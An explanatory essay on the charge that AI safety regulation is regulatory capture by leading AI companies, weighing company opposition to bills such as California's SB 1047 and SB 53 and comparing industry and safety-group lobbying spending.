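# Are AI safety advocates outspent by industry? The spending reply to the charge of regulatory capture

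## The charge that AI safety regulation serves incumbent companies

AI safety regulation loosely means binding rules on the companies that build the most capable AI models. Proposals in the United States range from requiring companies to publish a safety plan to requiring a government licence for any work on advanced AI. The nonprofits, campaigns and political committees that want such rules (safety groups, for short) say the models could cause catastrophes. Some of the largest developers have also asked for rules, which made critics suspicious. In 2023, for example, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, urged Congress to license companies that develop advanced AI. Critics charge that safety regulation mainly benefits incumbents, the companies already leading the industry, by keeping competitors out. Supporters of the rules usually reply that the industry itself campaigns against them.

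### What regulatory capture means

Critics call this regulatory capture, meaning that an industry shapes public rules, or prevents them, to benefit itself at the public's expense. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers. This excludes bad laws that no company sought and good laws that companies lobbied for. The definition is hard to apply to AI because people disagree about what the public interest is. The experts Wei and colleagues consulted named 14 different goals for regulation.

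The idea of regulatory capture goes back to the economist George Stigler, who argued in 1971 that regulation often reflects the interests of the regulated firms. In Stigler's analysis, capture is a predictable outcome, as *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) puts it, and can happen without corruption. In the classic case, incumbents support strict rules, such as licensing, that newcomers cannot meet. Later scholars added the reverse case, in which an industry gets rules weakened or blocked. Wei and colleagues' definition covers both a company that writes a licensing law to shut out rivals and one that blocks a useful safety law. Their examples of captured outcomes include high barriers to entry, rules too weak to protect the public, rules that nobody enforces, and poor federal policies that preempt (override) state ones. Most commentators on AI have only the licensing case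 in mind.

Wei held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 to find out which kind experts feared. The interviewees were current and former congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks and foundations in the United States, the European Union and Britain. He did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. He showed each interviewee a list of ways companies influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

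| Channel of influence | What companies do | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steer which problems, goals and measures officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobby, meet officials privately, speak at hearings and events | 13 |
| Academic capture | Fund or promote researchers who then influence officials | 10 |
| Information management | Withhold or select the facts that officials see | 9 |
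| Status | Profit from officials' deference to technical or social standing | 7 |
| Media capture | Influence journalists and coverage | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Give to campaigns or to officials | 4 |

Most of the experts worried that capture would lead to weak regulation or none. In discussing agenda-setting, for example, they described companies telling officials that rules would make the United States lose its race with China. Wei and colleagues report that only three experts raised the use of AI policy to affect competition, and two of those doubted that it was happening. One said that AI companies were not yet seeking regulatory moats because they had yet to commercialise their products. That reason no longer holds, since by August 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, was earning revenue at a rate of $65 billion a year. The other, an economist, said that regulatory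 barriers hardly matter when a single training run costs a billion dollars. This objection is stronger, because the cost of computing already keeps most potential rivals from developing frontier models, though it applies less to companies that build smaller ones.

Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews, finding some interviewees through referrals. The interviews show what informed outsiders feared in early 2024, but not how often capture occurs. Most interviewees did not think US policy on general-purpose AI was captured at the time, and Wei and colleagues warn against declaring it captured while the debate continues. AIAL's *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* later found 249 cases that fit patterns of corporate capture in 100 articles about the EU's AI Act and three international AI summits. That count depends on what reporters chose to cover, so it gives little idea of how common capture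 is.

### How a safety rule could protect incumbents

The economic argument behind the charge is that much of the cost of complying with a rule is fixed, so it takes a larger share of a small company's revenue. This can be true even if no one is lying. A developer has to hire lawyers, run tests and file reports whether it has a thousand customers or a hundred million. If compliance costs $5 million (an invented figure), it takes 0.05 percent of yearly revenue from a developer with $10 billion and 25 percent from a startup with $20 million.

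A fixed compliance cost also keeps out startups that expect their profit before compliance to be less than that cost. The incumbent pays the same cost, but it keeps customers the startups would have won and faces less pressure to lower its prices. If the extra profit exceeds the compliance cost, the incumbent gains from the rule. Economists call this raising rivals' costs. A company could therefore sincerely complain about the burden of a regulation and still be better off under it.

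Incumbents may also be able to reduce their own F. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want to turn their existing practices into law, which spares them new spending and forces competitors to match them. Regulators also depend on the industry for knowledge. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) cites Thomas Metcalf's 2025 article *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture* for three conditions that leave AI especially open to capture: rapid innovation, regulators who know less than the companies, and the concentration of resources in a few firms. A rule about dangerous capabilities in the newest models meets all three, since the people best able to define a sensible test mostly work for the companies that would have to pass it.

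The argument is strongest for licensing. An entrant with patient enough investors can pay compliance costs, but more money will not get it a licence that an agency refuses or delays. Some advocates of safety rules accept this. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), which proposed rules for the most capable models, acknowledges that licensing could centralise power in the licensed companies, and that rules drawn up with private-sector expertise could favour industry.

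Whether a particular bill would have this effect depends on the size of F, whether small companies have to pay it, and what the public gets in return.

### Fear as a route to protection

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, is the best-known person to make this charge. His *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) borrows the economist Bruce Yandle's theory of "bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists supported Prohibition because they thought alcohol was wicked, and bootleggers profited from the ban. Andreessen's Baptists sincerely believe that AI threatens humanity. His bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money in a cartel of government-approved vendors, protected from startups and from open-source models, which anyone may download and modify. He adds that the bootleggers usually win. His example is the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. Congress passed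 it to rein in banks that were "too big to fail", and the same banks then grew much larger.

The example is weaker than he makes it sound, because banks can grow after a law for reasons unrelated to it. Andreessen also did not identify his bootleggers. He told a podcast that "big companies basically want a government-protected cartel", but his firm declined to say which companies he meant (Confino, 2023, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen rips the ‘big companies’*). Yandle was more specific in Reason, where he himself applied the theory to Altman's call for licensing.

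Andreessen has a stake of his own, since his firm invests in startups. Its head of AI policy, Matt Perault, said in The Cognitive Revolution's *a16z on Protecting Little Tech* that the firm's policy aims are closely connected to the economics of its funds. Wei and colleagues cite Andreessen's essay among the accusations of capture whose sincerity they question because the accusations seem to serve the accuser, though such accusations can still be right.

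In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published an essay calling for "appropriate fear" of AI. David Sacks, a technology investor who became the Trump White House's AI adviser, replied that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Axios' *New AI battle* explained that the quarrel was partly about state law. The White House had backed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which Anthropic called "too blunt", and after the moratorium failed Anthropic endorsed a major AI bill in California.

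Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged that Clark and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "aren't faking it". He is probably right, and their sincerity is evidence against the idea that the fear is a sales tactic. But it does not answer the economic argument, in which a rule protects incumbents just as well whether or not its advocates are sincere.

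Sacks, who had by then left his White House post, repeated the accusation in August 2026. He said that a regulator would be "a DMV for AI" and that models would wait in line for approval, as Americans do for driving licences at state DMV offices. According to Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, Amodei replied that many of the rules Anthropic had favoured exempted companies below a certain revenue or training spend, or covered only the most advanced models. In the arithmetic above, an exemption sets F to zero for the small company, while the incumbent still pays it.

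This largely answers the simple form of the charge. It is a weaker answer for a startup that hopes to reach the frontier, because the startup would face the full cost once it crossed the threshold. It also doesn't address rules that offer a benefit to companies that can afford to comply. Perault raised this concern about SB 813, a California bill that would have given developers some protection from lawsuits if they opted in to outside oversight. If opting in were expensive enough, only the largest companies would get the protection, even though the bill wouldn't bar anyone from competing.

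Kahn accepts that large firms find compliance easier but thinks the rules can still be worth having. San Francisco regulates its restaurants heavily and still has more than 3,000 of them. Sacks prefers product liability, meaning lawsuits after harm has occurred, to an approval regime, according to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. Some supporters of regulation also worry about capture. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, calls for regulation but opposes leaving its design to Anthropic and OpenAI.

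### A donor network with ties to the labs

Another version of the charge concerns a philanthropy. Bordelon (2023), in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, reported for Politico that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy, whose money came mostly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, paid the fellows through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit it had in effect created in 2022. Three senators leading the Senate's work on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing a licensing regime, also had one, who had come straight from OpenAI.

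The funder had close ties to the companies. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI a grant in 2017, and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic. One of the funder's senior staff sat on Anthropic's board, and Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, was married to Anthropic's president. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that experts funded by Open Philanthropy would push for licensing and so entrench the leading companies. "There will only be a subset of companies positioned to accommodate a licensing regime," she told Bordelon.

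Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, called the idea that money motivated the funder or its grantees "misguided". He said the funder had played no active part in choosing or placing the fellows, and Moskovitz pledged to put any returns from Anthropic back into philanthropy. Levine also argued that rules aimed at frontier models fall on companies with vast resources and spare startups that build less dangerous systems, the same argument about thresholds that Amodei would make three years later. Horizon said it did not screen applicants for belief in long-term risks. But Bordelon found an August 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared the funder's interest in global catastrophic risks.

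Bordelon's report establishes access and a shared outlook. Whether that amounts to capture depends on whether Open Philanthropy counts as part of the industry, because the definition in Wei and colleagues requires industry influence. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, thought Open Philanthropy did count, and described the fellowships as the AI industry placing its own staff in Congress. Bordelon also reported that Clark, a co-founder of a company that licensing was supposed to enrich, had publicly opposed licensing in June 2023 because it "looks like picking winners", which weighs against the charge.

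### Talk of extinction and present harms

Some critics who want more regulation of AI companies make a different complaint, that talk of human extinction draws lawmakers away from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination, misinformation and loss of privacy. Raji holds this view as well as the one about licensing. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who co-wrote the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, told Bordelon that the two concerns might compete because people in Washington feel they get "one shot" before Congress loses interest in a technology. A spokesman for RAND, a think tank with Open Philanthropy funding, replied that analysts can and should discuss both kinds of risk at once.

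Kayser-Bril (2026) makes this case in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, written for AlgorithmWatch, a European group that monitors automated decision-making. Tobacco companies delayed regulation by casting doubt on the evidence of harm. He argues that AI executives found a better strategy, which is to warn of a large future danger that makes present ones look small and that only they seem able to manage. He points to Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, who spoke of extinction in September 2023, praised voluntary rules in the same speech, and some months later pushed to weaken much of the AI Act.

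This evidence shows only the order of events, and the European companies and governments that wanted a lighter AI Act had commercial reasons unrelated to extinction. Kayser-Bril does not claim to have found a plan, and thinks it more likely that executives noticed how well the story worked. He also expects the companies to escape strict rules, whereas Andreessen expects them to gain strict rules that shut out rivals. Kayser-Bril would therefore predict that a company that talks about extinction also lobbies against safety bills, which would be hard for Andreessen to explain.

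### The spending reply

The reply to this charge is that AI companies and their investors mostly fought safety rules, especially California's SB 1047, and outspent the groups that supported the rules. Companies seldom pay to defeat rules that would make them richer, so the industry probably didn't devise these rules for its own benefit.

The spending reply has two premises, which people often conflate. The first is that most of the companies and investors who stood to gain from safety rules, if the critics are right, opposed those rules. The second is that they spent more on opposing the rules than safety groups spent on supporting them. Each premise needs its own evidence, because an industry can oppose a bill without spending much on it, and can spend heavily in Washington on matters unrelated to AI safety.

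## Company opposition to safety bills, and what it proves

The main evidence for the first premise is the fight over SB 1047, a California bill that state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. The legislature passed it that August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

### What SB 1047 required

The bill applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train and took more than 10²⁶ computing operations, which was more than any known model had used at the time. Before releasing such a model, a developer would have had to assess whether it could cause or enable a catastrophe, meaning mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. The developer's other main duties would have been to publish and follow a safety plan, take "reasonable care" to prevent catastrophic harm, be able to shut the model down, and hire an outside auditor every year, according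 to Kohler and Klaus's *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance* (2024). If the model caused death, injury or property damage, the penalty for a first offence could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train it, according to *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of a later bill by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

Wiener had already weakened the bill to try to soften industry opposition. Garrison Lovely, a journalist sympathetic to the bill, described the amendments of 15 August 2024 in *The Tech Industry is the Biggest Blocker to Meaningful AI Safety Regulations* (2024). The amendments lowered the standard for developers from "reasonable assurance" that their models were safe to reasonable care. They scrapped a proposed agency, the Frontier Model Division, but kept a board to issue guidance and set auditing standards.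 They also stopped the state attorney general from seeking civil penalties unless a model had caused catastrophic harm or posed an imminent risk. The Assembly passed the amended bill by 49 votes to 15, and the Senate by 29 to 9.

In his veto message, Newsom agreed that California needed safety rules, but he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. So the threshold that spared small companies was one of his stated reasons for the veto.

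### Who opposed it

OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed the bill. *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry* (Lovely, 2024) reported that OpenAI took no public position until August, when it said that the federal government should handle serious AI risks. A Microsoft lobbyist told Lovely that the company was officially neutral but preferred a national law. According to Lovely, Andreessen Horowitz ran the most coordinated campaign, presenting itself as the defender of "little tech". Eight California Democrats in Congress also asked Newsom to veto the bill. More than 150 organisations and individuals opposed it, outnumbering its supporters by over three to one, according to Pluribus News' *AI advocacy signals new tech industry lobbying chapter in California*.

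Elon Musk, whose company xAI was building frontier models, gave the bill a tepid endorsement. Anthropic first asked for extensive changes. After the amendments, Anthropic wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but said it was not certain of this and did not endorse the bill.

### The argument from opposition

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, supported SB 1047. When OpenAI came out against it, he asked the bill's critics whether they would take back their claims that it would "enshrine OpenAI and others in Big Tech with a permanent monopoly". Lovely accused the industry of hypocrisy, because its leaders had called for regulation and then said that it was too soon, or that this was the wrong bill. Anthony Aguirre runs the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that backed the bill. He wrote in *Statement on the veto of California bill SB 1047* (Aguirre,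 2024) that the only reasonable interpretation of the "furious lobbying" was that the companies believed they should be accountable to no one.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and the author of a leading AI textbook, argued in September 2023, before SB 1047 existed, that technology companies had lulled governments into inactivity by telling them for decades that regulation stifles innovation (Taylor, 2023, *Spies, scientists, defense officials, and tech founders can’t agree*). A year later he signed a letter supporting the bill, which called it the "bare minimum" and disputed investors' claims that the risks were science fiction (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024, *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*). Russell did not compare the two sides' spending on either occasion, so he supports only part of the spending reply, the view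 that industry has held regulation back.

Mowshowitz's inference is a good one for SB 1047. OpenAI and Google knew their own costs and plans better than their critics did. If they had expected the bill to shut out competitors at a cost they could accept, they would have had little reason to fight it. Meta also opposed the bill, even though its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, warned that without open-source AI "Meta will be fine, but AI start-ups will just die". A company that believed this and cared only about its market share would have welcomed the bill, although Meta also had open models to protect.

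This opposition is strong evidence against the claim that the largest companies devised SB 1047 to entrench themselves. It is weaker evidence about the bill's effects, because a law can cost incumbents money and cost would-be rivals even more. That would be bad for competition, but it would not be capture if the incumbents lost too. Aguirre's reading goes too far, since a company may oppose a bill because it thinks the drafting is poor or wants a single national rule.

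### Liability without licensing

SB 1047 had no licensing regime, the feature that critics of capture fear most. Bengio and colleagues stressed this, noting that developers would not need an agency's permission to train or release a model. The bill relied instead on penalties and lawsuits. In his follow-up article, Lovely accepted that licensing "could maybe advantage established players", but argued that no firm wants more liability.

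He is probably right, and this limits what the opposition proves. OpenAI fought a California liability bill in 2024, but that is little evidence about whether it still wanted the licences Altman had requested a year earlier.

The only specific criticism Mowshowitz could find in OpenAI's four-page letter against SB 1047 was that the rules should be federal. He asked whether OpenAI would support an identical federal law. A company that expected to have more influence in Washington than in Sacramento could oppose the state bill and still hope to shape a national one to its advantage.

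### Investors in start-ups

People who make the spending reply usually count Andreessen Horowitz's campaign as part of the industry's opposition. But an investor in start-ups would fight a bill that it feared would entrench the leading developers, so the firm's campaign is to be expected if the capture charge is right.

Lovely points out that the firm had also invested in OpenAI and Facebook, and that a start-up able to spend $100 million on training a model could presumably afford to report on its safety practices. These are fair criticisms of the "little tech" argument, but they do not make the firm an incumbent that turned down protection. The relevant opposition for testing the charge is that of OpenAI, Google and Meta.

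### Positions on other bills

The leading developers took similar positions on other measures. The table leaves out New York's RAISE Act, which they opposed mostly through trade groups.

| Company | EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) | Preemption of state AI laws (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Lobbied against | Opposed | Opposed | Supported |
| Google | Lobbied against | Opposed | Its trade groups sought changes | Supported, with light federal rules |
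| Meta | Lobbied against | Opposed | Called it a step in the right direction after it passed | Supported |
| Anthropic | Not known to have lobbied against | Judged that benefits likely exceeded costs, after amendments | Supported | Opposed |

In Europe, two much smaller developers, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, also objected, and persuaded the French and German governments to resist the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The capture charge predicts this, because such rules are supposed to hurt smaller rivals. But it doesn't explain why OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft lobbied in the same direction, though they mostly avoided opposing the rules in public.

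SB 53, Wiener's narrower successor to SB 1047, became law in 2025. It requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. To meet industry objections, legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also raised the annual revenue threshold for the full duties from $100 million to $500 million. A smaller company that trains a model above 10²⁶ operations only has to publish basic information about it, report serious incidents and respect whistleblower protections. These thresholds make it hard to argue that the law keeps small companies out of the market.

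The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed more than 50 supporters of SB 53 and nine opponents, four of which would have accepted an amended bill. On SB 1047, opponents had outnumbered supporters. This reversal is a reason not to use such lists to measure political strength, let alone money.

Three of the nine were the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association. They complained that the bill exempted small developers, whose models they said could be just as risky, and noted that they had taken the same position on SB 1047. Newsom had made much the same point in his veto message. The groups may have meant this mainly as an argument against the bill, since their letter also asked for milder penalties and 60 days to correct violations. Even so, the complaint is awkward for the spending reply, because ending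 the exemption would have put compliance costs on smaller rivals of OpenAI, Google and Meta, all of which have been TechNet members.

Trade groups representing Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and others were also the main industry opponents of the RAISE Act. The bill resembled SB 53 but set fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. Its sponsor, Alex Bores, later became a target of industry election spending. Jack Clark of Anthropic also criticised the bill, so even the developer most open to regulation did not support every safety bill.

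Preemption is the clearest case of companies seeking fewer rules. In 2025 Meta and OpenAI supported overriding state AI laws without insisting on strong federal rules in their place. A company that wanted regulation to shut out its rivals would have had little reason to support this. But blocking useful rules is also a form of capture, and the one that most of the experts in Wei and colleagues' study feared. Evidence that companies fought safety rules therefore shows that advocates of those rules were not serving the industry, but it also makes it more plausible that the industry has captured policy by preventing regulation.

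Companies' positions on preemption have since become harder to interpret. A bipartisan House draft of June 2026 would freeze state laws on AI development for three years and require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). A company could support such a bill for the audits or for the freeze.

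### Rules that companies supported

While OpenAI was opposing SB 1047, it backed another California bill, AB 3211, which would have required watermarks on realistic AI-generated content. It said that states had a role to play on such issues, which is hard to reconcile with its argument that the issues in SB 1047 should be left to the federal government.

Mowshowitz, who had called the capture charge against SB 1047 nonsense, named capture as one of three possible motives for OpenAI's support for a watermarking mandate. OpenAI had reportedly developed a highly accurate watermark for text and kept it unreleased for a year, and he knew of no other company with similar technology, so a mandate might have cost its competitors more. He also suggested that OpenAI wanted to give Newsom something to sign instead of SB 1047, or that it simply thought the bill was a good idea, though he doubted this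 last was the main reason. Some of his readers thought rivals could build a watermark quickly, which would make capture a poor explanation. OpenAI's motive remains uncertain, but the case shows that a company can oppose one rule and support another that suits it better, so OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 doesn't prove that it wasn't seeking an advantage elsewhere.

Anthropic's record raises the same suspicion. According to Lovely's follow-up, it appears to have won most of the changes it wanted in SB 1047, including the limit on penalties before any harm had occurred. It also asked for weaker whistleblower protections, optional audits and the removal of customer checks by cloud providers, but did not get them. All these requests would have weakened the bill, and none would have extended it to smaller companies.

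A year later, in its letter supporting SB 53, Anthropic wrote that the bill would "formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow". This is the tactic that the former congressional staffer described to Wei and colleagues, and it gives some support to Sacks's accusation against Anthropic. However, SB 53 mainly forces other large developers to match Anthropic, because it exempts small ones from most of its duties. Anthropic said it wanted to stop developers from cutting back on safety to compete. It might also gain on OpenAI or Meta if they had to spend more to comply. This could support a charge that Anthropic sought an edge over other large companies, but not the usual charge that leading companies join forces against newcomers.

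### Capture after a law passes

Dean Ball, a policy analyst, opposed SB 1047 from the start. He was concerned about how officials and courts would use the law once it was enacted, and the companies' positions before the vote do not resolve that concern.

Mowshowitz argued that the first version of the bill would affect only a handful of companies, such as Meta and the French developer Mistral, and that critics wrongly assumed officials would enforce every clause to the letter. Ball (2024), in *A Rebuttal to Zvi Mowshowitz*, replied that Mistral was less than a year old and almost certainly had fewer than 50 employees. That version covered any model that performed as well as one trained with 10²⁶ operations, so he expected it to apply to more start-ups as training became cheaper. A developer who wrongly certified a model as safe risked prosecution for perjury. If officials did not enforce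 the law to the letter, Ball added, someone would have to decide when to apply it, and political pressure could influence that choice. Young companies might go bankrupt while courts worked out what the law meant.

Ball told a reader of another essay that capture of the proposed Frontier Model Division was "quite likely", because AI companies would have paid for its staff. A company can fight the creation of an agency and then try to influence it if that fails. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft have already shown that they can adapt in this way. They lobbied against the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models and later signed the EU's code of practice for complying with them.

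Wiener's amendments addressed many of Ball's specific complaints. The final version of SB 1047 had no Frontier Model Division and no perjury penalty, and officials could not have lowered the $100 million threshold. The objection applies even less to SB 53, because it creates no new regulator and only the legislature can change which companies it covers.

A law can favor leading AI companies even if all of them opposed it, and this concern is stronger for newer federal proposals. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were considering a power to block the release of unsafe models. An agency with that power could delay a newcomer's model while leaving the leaders' existing products on sale.

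### Company positions in 2026

The first premise describes 2024 and 2025 better than late 2026. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) found that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have all become vocal about regulating frontier AI, and some of their competitors have objected. The five disagree about what the rules should be. Anthropic split from Google and OpenAI over a Massachusetts proposal that would make large developers hire independent evaluators every four months, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*. In October 2026, the backlash to a leaked AI bill of Anthropic's own put the company on the defensive (Gold, 2026, *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash*).

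In September, Altman and Amodei both called for the leading developers to coordinate a slowdown. *Push for AI regulation mounts* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Amodei said some of this coordination would need an exemption from antitrust law. An agreement among market leaders to limit what they build, with the government's permission, is much closer to the cartel Andreessen described than anything in SB 1047. The agreement could also be expensive for these companies, and Altman said he was willing to tell investors that OpenAI had put safety ahead of profit. If only the leaders slowed down, their rivals could catch up, but if the government imposed the same limit on everyone, the leaders would keep their lead.

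Nonprofits that want binding rules have become wary of the companies' help. In September 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the Future of Life Institute and others wrote to Senate leaders, urging Congress to let the government, rather than AI companies, set mandatory safety standards and to leave states free to go further (ARI 2026).

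## What lobbying disclosures show about who spends more

The evidence for the second premise, that industry spent more than safety groups, comes mostly from lobbying disclosures. US federal law requires registered lobbyists and their employers to file these reports quarterly. The reports fall well short of a full record of what each side spent on AI rules, though people often cite them as one.

### What a disclosure contains

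A lobbying firm files a separate report for each client and states its income from that client. A company with its own lobbyists files a single report and states its total lobbying expenses. The reports also list the lobbyists' names, the chambers of Congress and agencies they contacted, and codes for broad issue areas such as transportation, according to GAO's *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* (2026), an annual review by Congress's auditors. Lobbyists describe the specific issues in their own words. They don't have to divide the money between issues or say whether they supported or opposed a bill.

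Hillier's *Feeling the Elephant* gives an example from the last quarter of 2024, when Microsoft paid West Front Strategies $60,000. The firm's report listed AI alongside cloud computing, privacy, government surveillance, antitrust and two patent bills, so anyone adding up spending on AI has to count all of the $60,000 or none of it.

The totals in individual reports seem fairly reliable. GAO checked a random sample of 101 reports and estimated that lobbyists could document their income or expenses in 94 percent of cases. But adding all the totals together counts some money twice. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025), a company's total must include its payments to outside firms and the share of its trade association dues that pays for lobbying, and those firms and associations also report their own lobbying. In the first quarter of 2026, for example,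 Anthropic spent $490,000 on outside lobbyists, according to a Bloomberg article that Mehlman Consulting reposted. The $1.6 million total for that quarter in Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) already includes that money.

The standard reporting method mostly leaves out lobbying of state governments, as well as advertising that urges voters to contact their representatives. Some organisations use the tax code's definition of lobbying instead, which includes both, and they may not subtract the state spending. Comparing what each side spent on SB 1047 therefore requires California's lobbying filings rather than federal totals.

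### The $94 million figure

An often-cited figure for "AI lobbying", $94 million in the first quarter of 2023, comes from OpenSecrets, a nonprofit that tracks money in politics. The Internet Patrol summarised it as the amount that 123 companies, universities and trade associations had spent lobbying on AI-related issues, and attributed $5.5 million of it to General Motors, more than to Meta or Alphabet. But Roll Call's *Lobbying reports show K Street is off to a strong start* (2023) put GM's lobbying on all subjects that quarter, including electric-vehicle credits and fuel economy, at about $5.1 million.

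The $94 million is therefore almost certainly the whole lobbying budget of every organisation that mentioned AI. OpenSecrets' later *Federal lobbying on artificial intelligence grows as legislative efforts stall* cautioned that the $55.5 million spent by five large technology companies covered "a host of different issues". OpenSecrets also produced a figure of $957 million for 2023, which Public Citizen's *Artificial Intelligence Lobbyists Descend on Washington DC* described as the amount that groups lobbying on AI spent on all issues that year.

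Totals like these set an upper limit on what the organisations spent on AI. They can also rise even if nobody spends more. If a company with a $5 million lobbying budget adds "artificial intelligence" to its list of issues, the total goes up by $5 million. Four of the ten largest lobbying spenders in the country mentioned AI in early 2023, according to Politico Pro. In Bloomberg Government's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington, Among Big Firms and Upstarts* (2025), Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology industry group, said of tech policy lobbyists that "you've probably rebranded yourself as an AI lobbyist".

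### Counts for 2025 and 2026

Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group that wants AI regulation, counts lobbyists instead of dollars, which avoids the problem of dividing up spending. For its report *Generative Influence*, Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) searched House disclosures for mentions of AI, autonomous vehicles or data centres. They found that 3,570 lobbyists, or 26 percent of all federal lobbyists, had worked on these issues at least once in 2025, up from 11 percent in 2022.

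Many lobbyists have several clients, so Tanglis and O'Grady also counted each pairing of a lobbyist with a client. Corporations and their trade groups accounted for 5,016 of the 6,110 pairings, or 82 percent. Unions, universities, advocacy groups and other non-corporate clients accounted for the rest. The US Chamber of Commerce had the most lobbyists, with 91, followed by Microsoft with 63 and Meta with 55. Andreessen Horowitz had 42.

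This count is good evidence that members of Congress hear about AI mostly from business, but weak evidence about lobbying on safety rules, because most of these businesses don't develop AI models. Walmart, Netflix and the American Hospital Association are among the 31 clients with the most lobbyists. A hospital group may want to know how Medicare will treat diagnostic software and have no view on catastrophic risk. Tanglis and O'Grady conclude that the surge in lobbying has "effectively throttled" federal regulation, but their count can't establish that.

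*AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*, from the news and data service Bloomberg Government, found that outside lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025. The total overstates spending on AI because it includes the whole fee from any report that mentions one of Bloomberg's keywords, which range from "large language model" to "smart glasses". But it leaves out what companies spend on their own lobbying staff.

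Some of the $130 million came from opponents of the AI companies. The Recording Industry Association of America, which wants to protect its members' copyrights from AI developers, paid outside lobbyists more than $1 million. That was about as much as Andreessen Horowitz paid, even after the venture firm's spending had more than tripled in a year. A composers' and publishers' association paid more than Anthropic did. Neither music group is a safety group, but the total includes their spending, so it can't all be counted as lobbying against regulation.

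POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, published in October 2026, covers only OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia. The three companies spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61 percent more than a year earlier. They have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability".

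That is an exaggeration. One of the three companies is Anthropic, which supported SB 53 and opposed preemption, and POGO acknowledges that some companies favour more oversight. The chipmaker Nvidia has a large stake in whether it can sell its products to China, so much of its lobbying may have nothing to do with safety rules for AI models.

### Industry and safety groups in the same year

A fair comparison needs the same kind of figure for both sides over the same period, and figures for 2023 allow a rough one. Four of the largest technology companies each spent more than $10 million on federal lobbying that year, while the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the lobbying arm of a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risk, spent $80,000, as TIME reported in 2024. The Future of Life Institute spent $50,000 in the first quarter, according to The Internet Patrol. At that rate, it would have spent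 $200,000 over the year, bringing the two groups' total to $280,000.

Anthropic could count as either industry or a safety advocate, because it develops AI and has backed some safety rules. It spent $210,000 on lobbying in 2023, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*.

| Anthropic's place | Industry, 2023 | Safety side, 2023 | Ratio |
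|---|---|---|---|
| With industry | Over $40.2 million | $280,000 | Over 140 to 1 |
| With safety groups | Over $40 million | $490,000 | Over 80 to 1 |
| Left out | Over $40 million | $280,000 | Over 140 to 1 |

The gap is so wide that Anthropic's position makes little difference. However, the industry figure includes lobbying on tax, privacy, antitrust and other issues, while the safety groups work mostly on AI. The four companies would have outspent even the larger safety total if they had used a little over 1 percent of their lobbying money to oppose safety rules. They probably spent that much at some point, but the filings don't show whether they did in 2023, when Congress was considering few such rules.

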